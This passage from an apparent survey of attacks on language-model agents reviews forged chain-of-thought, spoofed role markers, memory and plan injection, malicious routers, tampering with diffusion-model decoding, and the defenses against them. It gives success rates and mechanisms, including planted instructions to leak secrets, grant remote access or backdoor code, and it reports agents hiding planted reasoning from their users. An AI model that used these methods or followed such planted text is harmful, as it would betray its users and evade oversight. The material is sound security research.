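Singh trained another copy on LLaDA and found that TrajHijack succeeded on 89.9% of requests against the defended model and 76.1% against the original, a difference of about 22 requests out of 159. Singh calls this the Defense Inversion Effect and attributes it to how each model refuses. An ordinary model apologises at some length, so part of the apology may survive after the attacker erases the opening and pull the rest of the answer back towards a refusal. A model trained with A2D refuses by ending the text, so erasing the opening leaves no refusal words to counteract the planted agreement.

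This is plausible but not well established. The example refusal Singh quotes is nine words long and would fit inside the 20 erased positions. Longer refusals exist, but the paper doesn't report how many refusal words survived the erasure in each model. One might also expect the surviving end-of-text tokens to make a model stop, since A2D trains it to produce them in harmful contexts.

The result also seems inconsistent with A2D's 1.9% against ordinary prefills, which likewise supply an agreeable opening. Singh's copy of A2D may have been weaker than the original, but the paper doesn't report how that copy did against DIJA or an ordinary prefill, so we can't tell. The choice of opening also mattered more than the defense. An opening that agreed in general terms reached 95.0% on the undefended model, but Singh gives no A2D result for it. The experiment is good evidence that A2D training did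 not stop TrajHijack, but weaker evidence that the training made the model easier to attack.

### DiffuGuard

Retraining isn't always possible, and Li, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuGuard*, change the sampler instead. Their defense has two parts. One adds randomness when the sampler chooses which predictions to commit, so that a slightly less confident refusal has a chance against a confident agreement. The score for each prediction becomes

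$$(1-\alpha_n)\cdot\text{confidence} + \alpha_n\cdot\text{random number},$$

where $\alpha_n$ is largest in the first round and falls to zero in the last, because too much randomness makes the text worse.

The other part is an audit. Before the real run, the model reads the plain request by itself, and the software stores the average of the model's internal activations to compare with the average from the first round of the real run. A large difference suggests that a template has pulled the model away from its normal reaction. Many samplers finish an answer one block at a time. If the difference is large, DiffuGuard masks part of the first block again and has the model refill it with different tokens.

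Across four models and six kinds of test, DiffuGuard reduced average attack success from 47.9% to 27.8%. The often-quoted figure of 14.7% was measured with a safety reminder added to the system prompt. Against DIJA on LLaDA, the audit reduced success from 98.7% to 51.9%, while the random choice alone reduced it only to 98.1%. The random choice helped more against some attacks written as ordinary prompts, but it lowered LLaDA's score on a mathematics test from 74.5% to 71.7%.

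The audit requires knowing which part of the input is the plain request and which is the attacker's template. It would probably also miss TrajHijack, because the audit takes its measurement in the first round, before the tampering happens.

### Recovery training

Yamabe and Sakuma train the model to recover from the kind of damage they found. They plant part of a harmful answer, have the model finish it, and use a separate reward model to score the result for safety and usefulness. They start with a small amount of planted text and increase it during training. When they used a large amount from the beginning, the model did not learn to recover.

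For changes at round 16 of 128, this training cut attack success on LLaDA from 88.7% to 8.3%. The same training without planted text cut it only to 76.7%, so most of the drop came from practice with damaged states. For changes at round 32, success fell only from 96.7% to 50.7%. Yamabe and Sakuma say a model can't produce a sensible, safe answer around so many fixed harmful words. DIJA's success fell from 92.0% to 35.7%, a much smaller drop than Jeung and colleagues report for A2D.

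Average scores on 11 tests of general ability hardly changed, but LLaDA's score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 22.0% to 17.1%. The method also worked less well on MMaDA, a model whose original safety training was weak, where 34.3% of attacks at round 16 still succeeded.

Yamabe and Sakuma's work predates TrajHijack, so they did not test against it. Their training ought to be relevant, because it teaches the model to refuse after something has gone wrong, even if the original refusal is gone. A planted agreement is also much shorter than the harmful text in their hardest tests. But the model would have to recognise the danger from the request and a mild opening, since the state might contain no openly harmful words.

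### Does it help to commit refusals sooner?

Refusal-Aware Early Commitment, which Wang and colleagues proposed in September 2026, tries to preserve refusals that models predict and then abandon. In the early rounds, the sampler adds up the probability of a set of refusal words at each opening position. It immediately commits the most likely refusal word if the total is high enough for three rounds in a row and exceeds the total for words of agreement, and if at least one refusal word is among the top predictions.

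The gains were modest. On LLaDA, DIJA's success rate fell from 8.6% to 6.7% on one set of requests and from 40.5% to 34.0% on a harder set. On Dream, it fell from 26.5% to 12.75% on the harder set. LLaDA's rate for one set of plain harmful requests rose slightly, from 1.3% to 1.6%. The starting figures are well below those in other studies, where DIJA succeeded on 58% to 99% of requests to LLaDA, so percentages from different papers aren't directly comparable.

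Early commitment helps against an attacker who can only send prompts, because the sampler then keeps the refusal. It doesn't stop an attacker who can erase committed tokens, since it only puts more refusal words where TrajHijack clears them. The sampler might try to commit a refusal again, but the planted agreement would make agreeing words more likely, and the defense does nothing when they are more likely than refusal words. Wang and colleagues did not test an attack that erases tokens.

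Singh similarly argues that training a model to refuse more confidently shouldn't matter once the attacker has removed the refusal. The extra preference training in LLaDA-1.5 indeed made no clear difference to TrajHijack. But this is only a mild test, because LLaDA-1.5 may not have had a much stronger refusal to erase. In the experiments by Jeung and colleagues, it was barely safer than LLaDA on plain harmful requests.

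### Can the sampler notice tampering?

A sampler could also look for tampering directly. Singh tested two simple checks against 50 attacks on LLaDA. One counts the masks and raises an alarm if the number increases from one round to the next, which should never happen. It caught 7 of the attacks. The other, a self-consistency check, stores the model's predictions for the opening of the answer and raises an alarm if more than half of those positions no longer match. It caught all 50. Neither check raised any false alarms.

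The mask count fails because the attacker writes tokens as well as erasing them. Suppose the model has filled nine of the opening positions. If the attacker erases all nine and writes twelve tokens, the answer has three fewer masks, as it might after a normal round. The count rises only when the attacker erases more tokens than they write. Singh attributes the mask count to DiffuGuard, although the main description of DiffuGuard contains no such check. DiffuGuard's repair step masks committed tokens again, as does the method in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), so a strict mask count could flag both defenses as attacks.

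The self-consistency check does better because it is based on the tokens themselves. TrajHijack replaces a confident refusal with an agreement, so nearly every word in the opening changes. Singh argues that an attacker could evade the check only by writing a refusal, which would defeat the purpose of the attack, but did not test an attacker who knew about the check. The check also covers only the opening, and Wang and colleagues found that an agreement planted three quarters of the way through still led LLaDA to unsafe answers on 29.7% of requests. They planted it before the first round, so it is uncertain how well this would work after a refusal had settled. Even for the attack Singh tested, the check's record of 50 catches in 50 attempts is compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%.

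Both checks are also code in the sampler, so someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can delete them. TrajHijack is easiest for that kind of attacker. The checks can help only when a trusted party, such as the provider, runs the sampler and an attacker can change the state in some other way. For example, a service might let customers send back a half-finished answer to continue from, or an intruder might access the server's memory between rounds. Streaming unfinished text to customers, as Mercury 2 can do, does not by itself let them change it.

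An even simpler defense is for a trusted sampler to keep its own copy of the committed tokens and refuse to continue from anything else. Comparing predictions is useful when the service wants to allow some changes, such as a customer rewriting a paragraph, and has to decide which look suspicious. The comparison could also flag harmless rewrites, and Singh's test does not measure how often it would.

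### Can a half-noised image bring back an erased concept?

Image diffusion models have a similar weakness in principle. Developers sometimes fine-tune an image model to forget a concept, such as nudity or a living artist's style. They usually want the model to stop producing the concept when a prompt asks for it. Normal generation starts from pure noise, so the prompt does most of the steering. But many image programs can also start from an existing picture with noise added. In the standard formulation, that state is

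$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $x_0$ is the picture, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. At $\bar{\alpha}_t = 0.25$ the picture still has half its original strength. If it shows the forgotten concept, the model receives the outlines of that concept without any word for it in the prompt.

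If the fine-tuning mainly broke the link between a word and an image, the model may still be able to denoise a picture of what the word describes. If it also removed the visual knowledge, the model should have trouble restoring the details. A partly masked image works much like one of DIJA's templates, because the visible part stays fixed and the model has to fill in the rest to match.

A finished picture that shows the concept is weak evidence that the model retained it, because the attacker's starting image already showed it. With little added noise, almost any image model would return something close to that image. A fair test would give the same starting image to a model that had never learned the concept and compare the results, preferably with enough noise to hide the details. For a partly masked image, the judge should look only at the area the model filled in.

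## Can an outsider imitate a model's own thoughts?

An attacker who can't write to the reasoning trace can still send the model a message or publish a document that an agent will read. The attack works if the model treats that text as its own reasoning.

### Role confusion

A model is supposed to trust a passage according to the role the chat template gives it. It should follow a user's instructions, use a web page only as information, and act on the conclusions of its own reasoning. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge a passage's role largely by how it sounds, so text that imitates a role receives the trust meant for that role. They call this role confusion.

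They tested this with an attack called CoT Forgery (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace). A helper model writes false reasoning in the target model's style, concluding that a harmful request is allowed. The attacker then sends the request and the forged reasoning together in one ordinary user message. Without the forged reasoning, six OpenAI models each complied with at most 4% of 313 harmful requests. With it, o4-mini and two GPT-OSS models each complied with more than 80%, and three GPT-5 models complied with 17% to 52%.

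The attack also worked on agents. The researchers hid a command in 100 web pages, telling agents to upload a file of secrets, and asked agents to summarise the pages. Given the command alone, most of the models followed it in 0% to 2% of runs, and the smaller GPT-OSS model did so in 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the rates to between 56% and 70%.

Forged reasoning worked almost as well when it made no sense. Reasoning that allowed a request because of the user's clothes or the time of day succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible reasons. If the models had been weighing an outsider's argument, the absurd reasons should have been much less convincing. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models treated the forgery as a decision they had already made.

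Brůna and colleagues, by contrast, found that forged reasoning almost never worked without a prefill. But they tested other models, and their forgeries were plans for carrying out the request, not arguments that it was allowed. The forged safety assessments that worked on GPT-OSS-120B in the FAR.AI study are closer to CoT Forgery in both content and result.

### Does the style cause the effect?

To find out, Ye and colleagues had the helper model rewrite each forgery in ordinary prose while keeping its argument. Average success fell from 61% to 10%. Turning the clipped, note-like sentences into normal ones was enough to reduce it to 26%, and replacing one stock phrase reduced it to 42%. (The paper attributes these last two figures to GPT-OSS-20B with a starting rate of 61%, although it elsewhere puts that model above 80%.)

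The test is good evidence that wording matters more than the argument. The wording may work by changing the role the model perceives, but a rewrite might also make the text sound less certain or less official, so the researchers had to look inside the model to test that explanation.

They took passages of ordinary web text and placed each one inside the markers for five different roles. They then trained a probe to identify the role. Since the words were the same in every version, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. For a token $t$ with activation $h_t$, the probe estimates

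$$\text{CoTness}(t) = P(\text{reasoning} \mid h_t),$$

the probability that the model represents the token as its own reasoning.

The researchers applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with GPT-OSS-20B. The model's reasoning averaged 85% with the correct markers, 83% when they removed all the markers, and 85% when they put the whole conversation inside a user message. The style of the text evidently produced the same internal pattern as a real reasoning marker, and a user marker did not cancel it.

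In the attacks, forged reasoning scored 79% on average, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning and 29% for the forgeries rewritten in ordinary prose. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% among the lowest-scoring forgeries to 90% among the highest. Half of those attempts used the rewritten forgeries, so some of this rise repeats the result of the rewriting test.

Another experiment kept the attacker's command fixed and changed the text around it, for example by stating that the command came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack's success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the model's representation of the command came to resemble user text. This makes role confusion a convincing explanation, but the researchers changed the representation by changing the surrounding text, which could have influenced the model in other ways.

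### H-CoT and Chain-of-Thought Hijacking

An earlier attack, *H-CoT* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), imitated the thoughts that OpenAI's o1 displayed to its users. The paper distinguishes thoughts in which a model decides whether a request is allowed from those in which it works on the answer. When the user's message contained a false approval, o1 still refused. When the message imitated work already in progress, the attack succeeded in 94.6% of attempts on 50 harmful requests presented as teaching material, compared with 0.8% without the imitation. Although the imitations came from o1, they also succeeded in 98% of attempts on o3-mini.

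Kuo and colleagues suggest that a statement about permission triggers a safety check, while text that shows the task already under way leads the model to skip it. That can't be true of all models, because the forgeries in CoT Forgery were statements about permission and usually worked on o4-mini. The false approvals in the o1 test may have been poor imitations, or o1 and o4-mini may differ.

H-CoT was less successful when another team used it for comparison. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran it on 100 requests from a different test set. It succeeded on 60% to 66% of them against three models and on 11% against Claude 4 Sonnet.

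Their own attack has a similar name but does not forge any reasoning. It pads the harmful request with a long, harmless puzzle, and the model reasons about the puzzle, often for more than five minutes, before it reaches the request. The attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of requests across the same four models. A check for forged reasoning would not detect it, because the model wrote all of the reasoning itself.

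Zhao and colleagues call the proposed mechanism refusal dilution. In Qwen3-14B, they identified a direction $v$ in the model's activations that was tied to refusal. When they removed it, compliance with harmful requests rose from 11% to 91%. They then measured the strength of the refusal signal as

$$R = \langle h_{\text{last}}, v \rangle,$$

where $h_{\text{last}}$ is the activation at the last input token. For harmful requests, $R$ fell as they lengthened the puzzle reasoning from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. Length may not be the whole explanation, since the attack succeeded on 72%, 76% and 68% of requests when they set GPT-5-mini to minimal, low and high reasoning effort.

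### Do think tags make a forgery more convincing?

If style matters so much, the markers around a forged thought might add little. Illendula, Livingston and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin tested this in *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) using think tags, which open and close a reasoning trace.

In their first experiment, the researchers gave an assistant the records of 150 fictional bank customers and told it not to reveal them. The attacker's message contained a short false thought followed by a request for the data. The researchers sent 100 such messages ten times each to three models, with and without think tags, for a total of 6,000 trials. They counted an attack as successful if any protected value appeared in the reasoning or the answer.

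| Model | Success without think tags | Success with them |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3.8% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 11.8% | 10.6% |

The tags more than tripled the success rate on GLM-5.3-Flash but made no clear difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Most of the increase on GLM came from one family of messages, which exploit the structure of a model's output. Their success rate rose from 1.2% to 17.5%. Many of the other messages did not sound much like reasoning, and some imitated log entries or orders from an administrator, so the experiment tests the effect of tags better than the effect of imitated thought.

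The second experiment used text that did sound like reasoning. An agent had to summarise a business document in which the researchers had planted instructions either to give an outsider remote access to the agent's machine or to add a backdoor to a code repository. They wrote the instructions in the reasoning style of MiniMax-M2.5, the reasoning style of GLM-5.2, or the style of a user. They ran each combination 50 times, for a total of 1,200 trials.

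| Planted text | MiniMax: remote access | MiniMax: backdoor | GLM: remote access | GLM: backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's reasoning, with tags | 42% | 50% | 0% | 2% |
| MiniMax's reasoning, no tags | 8% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM's reasoning, with tags | 20% | 14% | 16% | 0% |
| GLM's reasoning, no tags | 6% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| User's instructions, with or without tags | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

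The instructions written in a user's voice never succeeded in 400 trials, while those in MiniMax's own style with tags succeeded almost half the time. The tags made success on MiniMax about five times as likely, a much larger effect than expected from the gardening test.

Illendula and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not separate a model's voice from its plan. To get text in a model's own voice, they asked that model to carry out the harmful task and copied its reasoning, so the planted text also contained the model's own plan. Either the voice or the plan could have made the attack work. GLM's reasoning also had some success on MiniMax, so a model's own plan is not essential. The version in a user's voice differed in another way, because it presented the task as a security exercise.

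The agents often failed to mention the planted reasoning in their final response. MiniMax did not mention imitations of its own reasoning in about 70% of runs with tags, but it nearly always reported instructions in a user's voice. Removing the tags sometimes made an agent much more likely to report the reasoning. GLM failed to mention MiniMax's reasoning in 92% of remote-access runs with tags and in 22% without them. But MiniMax became slightly less likely to report GLM's reasoning when the tags were removed.

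### Why is removing the tags a weak defense?

A harness can delete think tags and other role markers from outside text before the model reads it. On MiniMax, this would have prevented most of the successful attacks. But some attacks worked without tags, and CoT Forgery relies on style rather than tags.

A filter also has to recognise the markers. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) put forged system and user turns inside tool results by copying the target's chat template. This raised average success across six open-weight models from 5.2% to 32.1% on AgentDojo, a standard test of attacks on agents. The attack still did better than plain text after they randomly altered a tenth of the template's characters, which would defeat a filter that looks for exact matches. Markers from a related model can also work. GPT-OSS's markers raised success from 6.4% to 40.1% on GPT-4o, whose template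 is not public.

Chang and colleagues also tried adding a brief forged thought that agreed to follow the instruction. The attack's success rate on AgentDojo rose from 54.8% to 66.1% on Qwen3 but fell slightly on GPT-OSS, from 51.4% to 48.6%. The forged turns accounted for most of the attack's success.

Many services neutralise typed markers instead of deleting them. Ye and colleagues explain in a write-up last updated in June 2026 that the software can split a typed think tag into several ordinary tokens, so the model never receives the reserved token that a real tag produces. This blocks an exact forgery, but the model can still respond to text that resembles a real marker. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026), forged user turns made of ordinary tokens still succeeded 35.8% of the time on GLM-4.5. The protection is still worth having, because *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) describes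 models for which an instruction to treat the user's message as data stopped plain-text attacks but not forged turns, while removing the reserved token stopped the forged turns too.

Training a model to ignore one kind of cue may leave it vulnerable to another. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash was almost never misled by the content of a passage but often by fake markers, while GPT-5.4 was misled more often by content. After being trained to resist misleading content, Qwen3.5-27B identified the right source in at most 36.2% of cases with fake markers. Training against fake markers did not protect against misleading content.

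In the bank experiment, about a fifth of all leaks appeared only in the reasoning, where a filter on final answers would miss them. Illendula and colleagues warn that removing tags can move leaks there, because these leaks made up a larger share of the total without tags. By their figures, the number of reasoning-only leaks rose from about 18 to 33 on Qwen3.8-27B when tags were removed, but fell from about 19 to 11 on GLM-5.3-Flash.

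### Can the probes detect an imitation?

The harness tracks where each passage came from, so it could compare the true source with the role that a probe finds inside the model. If the model represents part of a web page as a user message, something is probably wrong. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* reports that such probes separated attacks from harmless text almost perfectly. The researchers trained them on made-up conversations of random tokens, which contained no attacks. Asking the model who wrote each passage also worked at first, but attackers could evade that check by planting instructions on how to answer.

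Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, got weaker results with an adapted version of the original probes, which measured how closely outside text resembled a system message. The probe scored a random attack higher than a random harmless input 71% of the time on a Qwen model and 77% on a Gemma model, compared with 50% for guessing. For successful attacks, the figures were 82% and 80%, as expected if role confusion helps attacks work.

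The two studies' results probably differ because of the attacks they tested as well as the probes they used. The near-perfect result covers only attacks that imitated another role and had fooled the model at least once in eight runs, whereas Gupta and Tembey included many failed attacks and some that did not rely on imitation. A role probe can't be expected to catch an instruction that works without imitating another role. The probe also needs access to the model's activations, so a customer of a hosted model couldn't run one.

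### Which models does this apply to?

Ye and colleagues probed four open-weight models with 20 billion to 120 billion parameters. GPT-OSS-20B, the model in the gardening test, separates the roles unusually clearly, and they report that other models less often have a distinct internal signal for reasoning. CoT Forgery also worked on GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2-Instruct and MiniMax-M2, with success rates of 74% to 92%, so there is broader evidence for the attack than for the internal measurements.

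The write-up adds that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning, but it gives no success rates for them. They seem to detect it by how its style differs from that of their own reasoning, so a better imitation might still work. Ye and colleagues also worry that such models will start to distrust their genuine reasoning.

The Texas study tested only open-weight models, and its two experiments used different sets of them. GLM-5.3-Flash was the most sensitive to tags in the bank experiment, but the researchers did not test it as an agent or with text in its own reasoning style. The agent experiment covered only two models, and the best attack on one almost never worked on the other.

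## What happens when an agent's plan, memory or messages are altered?

A forged thought in a web page can mislead an agent while it reads the page, but a false entry in the agent's scratchpad can mislead it for much longer, because the agent saves the scratchpad and rereads it during later tasks. If several people share the agent, the entry can also affect users who never saw its source.

### Where can someone change the scratchpad?

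An agent plans a task, acts, observes the result and stores a record of what happened. On a later task, it retrieves the records that seem relevant and repeats these steps.

| Step | What the scratchpad holds | How someone could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A list of subtasks | Edit the saved plan |
| Act | The tool call the model wrote | Alter the call before the harness runs it |
| Observe | A tool result or another agent's message | Alter it on the way to the agent |
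| Store | Notes and transcripts | Edit the file or database, or get the agent to save something false |
| Retrieve | Old records chosen for the new task | Plant records that resemble the expected request |

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, write the agent's context at step $t$ as

$$c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t),$$

where $p_t$ is the user's request, $d_t$ is outside data such as web pages, $k$ is fixed knowledge and $h_t$ is the stored history. Ordinary prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that the agent reads, changes $p_t$ or $d_t$. Memory injection changes $h_t$. An attacker can do this directly, by editing the database, or indirectly, by sending the agent text in one session that it saves and rereads in another.

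Strictly speaking, only a direct edit to the agent's plan, memory or messages is state tampering. In an indirect injection, the agent writes the record itself, so the record would pass a provenance check that only verifies whether the agent wrote it.

### A false note about a meeting room

Suppose an agent books rooms for everyone in a company and keeps shared notes. On Monday, someone adds a false note that Room 4 is closed for repairs and that its bookings go to Room 9 in another building. On Thursday, a colleague asks the agent to book Room 4 for a client visit.

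The harness looks for relevant notes. A common method turns the request $q$ and each note $m$ into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, $E(q)$ and $E(m)$, and ranks the notes by

$$\text{score}(q, m) = \cos\big(E(q), E(m)\big).$$

The false note scores highly because it is about booking Room 4, and the note's author isn't a factor in the formula. The agent reads the note, bases its plan on it and books Room 9 instead. The booking system confirms the reservation without an error, and the client goes to the wrong building.

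The agent then records that it booked Room 9 because Room 4 was closed. This genuine record supports the false note. Even if someone deletes the note on Friday, the record could lead the agent to book Room 9 again. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls this laundering. False information can gain a more trustworthy source when the agent summarises it, when a trusted tool repeats it, or when an attacker plants several records that agree. Laundering attacks succeeded up to 68% of the time against the existing defenses tested in the paper.

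### False memories in financial agents

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues tested both kinds of memory injection on ElizaOS, a framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. ElizaOS keeps the history from all its users and platforms in one database. In the direct attack, they added an entry to the database of an agent that handles transfers. When a user then asked for a transfer to one address, the agent sent the money to another.

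For the indirect attack, the researchers sent a message on Discord that imitated ElizaOS's stored records and ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and saved the whole message. When a user later requested a transfer on X, a different platform, the agent sent the money to the attacker's address. Both demonstrations used test currency.

The researchers then built a benchmark of 135 multistep tasks and 564 attacks and tested four models on it. They put the same core instructions in either a tool's output or a retrieved memory. The tool-output version was framed more persuasively, including by using the user's name, while the memory had only a neutral introduction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never followed the instructions in tool output but followed those in memory 55.1% of the time.

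The benchmark simulates memory by adding the false record to the prompt, so retrieval never fails. The 55.1% therefore measures the risk once the agent has retrieved a false record, and a real attack would succeed less often. All four models also date from early 2025 or before.

Additional training helped more than warnings in the system prompt. On 121 attacks against simpler tasks, it cut the attack success rate on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 85.1% to 1.7%. The training data contained memory injections, so this doesn't show how the model would handle an unfamiliar kind of attack.

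### Adding steps to a plan

Some agents keep no history between sessions, which seems to protect them from memory injection. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) attacked one of these, a web-browsing agent called Agent-E, in *Context manipulation attacks*. Its planner divides the user's task into steps, a second model carries them out in a browser, and the planner reviews the plan after each step. In an attack they call plan injection, the researchers added steps to the first version of the plan without changing the user's request or the web pages.

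The added steps worked best when they fit the task. When the goal was to leak the user's personal details, unrelated steps never succeeded, steps related to the task succeeded 35.6% of the time, and steps that led gradually from the task to the leak succeeded 53.3% of the time. Related steps also changed the agent's answers to 94.7% of opinion questions but only 18.7% of factual ones, perhaps because the agent could find the correct facts online.

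The researchers compared plan injection with prompt injection on 45 browsing tasks, using two agents, Agent-E and Browser-use. Browser-use has no separate planner, so they edited its history instead. Without defenses, both kinds of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. The researchers then marked all web content as data and added safety rules to the system prompt. Prompt injection succeeded much less often with these defenses, but a single edit to the plan or history still succeeded 46% of the time on Agent-E and up to 63% on Browser-use.

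The markers surrounded only the web content, so nothing identified the added steps as suspect. The comparison is a fair test of common defenses, but it can't show how well the models would have resisted if the harness had also marked the plan as untrusted.

Plan injection requires write access to the plan or history. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get this access through unprotected files on the user's device, third-party cloud storage or a malicious browser extension. They also cite a DeepSeek database that exposed chat histories to the public, although someone who can read a history can't necessarily change it.

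### Planting memories with ordinary requests

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, an attack that needs only a normal user's access. It targets agents that save past requests with their reasoning and reuse those most similar to a new request as worked examples.

The attacker asks about a chosen subject, such as a patient's record, and adds a claim that the information is now stored under a different patient. The agent reasons from that claim and saves the exchange. The attacker then asks similar questions, each time with less of the added claim. The agent retrieves the planted records as examples, so it keeps making the substitution even after the claim is gone. The last records pair a normal-looking question with wrong reasoning. In the office example, a request for Room 4 would bring up several earlier requests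 for Room 4 that the agent had answered by booking Room 9.

Dong and colleagues tested agents for shopping, medical records and general questions. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's requests produced a planted record, and 76.8% of later questions about the subject led to the wrong reasoning. The average attack success rate ranged from 57.0% for patient records to 98.9% for a shopping agent using GPT-4o.

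The memories in these tests were small. The attacker made 10 or 15 requests for each subject, mixed with only 30 or 50 ordinary ones. Increasing the ordinary requests from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate on patient records from 68.9% to 31.1%, but hardly changed it on the shopping agent. A memory with thousands of genuine records might therefore protect some agents and not others.

### An attack that needs only one message

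Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InjecMEM*, reduced the attack to a single message with two parts. One is a passage full of common terms from a topic, which makes the memory system likely to retrieve the message when someone asks about that topic. The other is a short string that makes the model give a fixed reply. The researchers found the string with a search similar to GCG, but they tested each candidate in many different contexts and positions, since an attacker can't predict what else the agent will retrieve. The overall success rate is

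$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{target reply} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

For the memory systems MemoryOS and MemGPT, this was 35.6% (46.5% × 76.6%) and 18.1% (37.2% × 48.6%), respectively. Retrieval became less likely as the agent stored more conversations. On MemoryOS, the planted message appeared for 61.4% of first questions about the topic, but for only 35.4% averaged over the first 50.

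To find the string, the attacker needs the weights of the model or of a closely related one. A string optimised on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model never worked on the 3- or 14-billion-parameter versions. A string optimised jointly on the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions worked on them 36.8% and 64.2% of the time, respectively, after retrieval. The target output was a fixed, insulting refusal to answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the method could make an agent take a wrong action, such as booking the wrong room.

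The four attacks make different assumptions about memory:

| Attack | How the attacker writes | Does it need shared memory? | What must retrieval do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False memories in ElizaOS | Edits the database, or sends a message that the agent saves | Only for a message to affect other users | Return the false record |
| Plan injection | Edits the current plan or history | No | Nothing, because the agent rereads its plan |
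| MINJA | Makes several ordinary requests | Yes, unless the attacker can use the victim's account | Return similar past tasks as examples |
| InjecMEM | Sends one message, or plants text through a compromised tool | Yes for a message, no for a compromised tool | Return the original text word for word |

### Do intermediaries really alter responses?

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) looked for dishonest behavior by gateways, which they call routers. They tested 28 paid routers from online marketplaces and shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into responses. Seventeen routers used cloud credentials that the researchers had left as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a researcher's wallet.

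Nine out of 428 is about 2%, but the sample doesn't represent every kind of gateway, such as the ones large companies run themselves. The true number in the sample may also be higher, because a router can wait for particular conditions before attacking. Two of those tested used such evasion methods.

Altered tool calls are especially dangerous because the harness may run them before anyone reads them. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that an agent can't tell whether a response is exactly what the provider sent, and that a coding agent's commands can carry the same authority as the developer's. Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected decoy routers and observed 401 coding sessions in which the agent ran autonomously.

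*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) describes four ways to insert a malicious call:

- replace the whole response with the call
- add the call to the genuine response
- add the call and rewrite the explanation to match
- mix another set of next-token probabilities into the model's own, so that the call appears during generation

If an attacker alters an agent's response and also rewrites the explanation in it, the change is harder to spot once the harness has saved the response as history, because the stated reason and the action agree.

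Liu and colleagues evaluated three defenses that the customer can run: blocking any tool call that a fixed policy doesn't allow, screening responses for anomalies, and keeping a log that nobody can rewrite. Only the policy can stop a harmful call without detecting that someone altered the response. But it wouldn't stop an altered call that complies with it, such as a booking for the wrong room.

### Altered messages between agents

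When several agents share a task, each one works from what the others send. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of four in which each agent does part of the work and passes the rest on. No agent has all the facts needed for the answer, and one of the four is malicious.

| What the malicious agent did | Wrong final answers, gpt-6.1-sol | Wrong final answers, Qwen3.8-27B |
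|---|---|---|
| Gave the user a false answer | 100% | 100% |
| Passed on a false intermediate result | 46% | 86% |
| Altered the list of completed work | 43% | 56% |

These rates cover only tasks that the team normally solved and that reached the malicious agent. With gpt-6.1-sol, a little over 70% of the normally solved tasks reached that agent, so altering the intermediate material spoiled about a third of all normally solved tasks. The less direct attacks were better disguised but failed more often, because later agents could still reach the right answer. Signed records can expose changes to another agent's work, but not a false result that the malicious agent signed itself.

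An attacker can also alter messages between honest agents. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) simulated an intermediary that rewrites messages and measured how often this made the final output wrong. On two programming benchmarks, the attack always succeeded against teams built with the AutoGen framework. On multiple-choice questions, its success rate against teams built with CAMEL ranged from 1.4% to 89.8%, depending on how the agents were connected. As with gateways, encrypted connections don't prevent this tampering.

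Their defense, also called MIRROR, sends each message by $k$ routes and accepts it only if more than half agree, so it works as long as fewer than $k/2$ routes are compromised. With five routes, attacks never succeeded when the attacker controlled one or two, and always succeeded with three or more. The researchers acknowledge that this follows from the design. The five routes shared the same underlying service, so the experiment didn't test whether routes from different companies would be independent. If one company ran three of the five, compromising that company would be enough for an attack to succeed.

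The damage can outlast the task, because, as *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) warns, an altered message can pass into summaries and long-term memory.

### Can a filter keep false memories out?

One defense is to check each memory before the agent saves it. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested a filter that caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections and flagged only 1.5% of harmless texts containing suspicious words, but the filter rejected none of 360 poisoned memories. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) explains that such filters fail because a poisoned memory, like the note about Room 4, can look just like a valid fact or past experience and contain no command to detect.

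A filter can also be too narrow or too broad. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to screen MINJA's requests. Instructions written for the medical version of the attack caught 131 of 135 requests on one medical dataset but none of the 135 sent to the shopping agent. More general instructions caught 53 of the shopping requests but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless medical ones. Even an accurate filter can miss records that do harm only in combination. *MemPoison* (2026) points out that the filter has to judge each record without knowing which others the agent will later retrieve with it.

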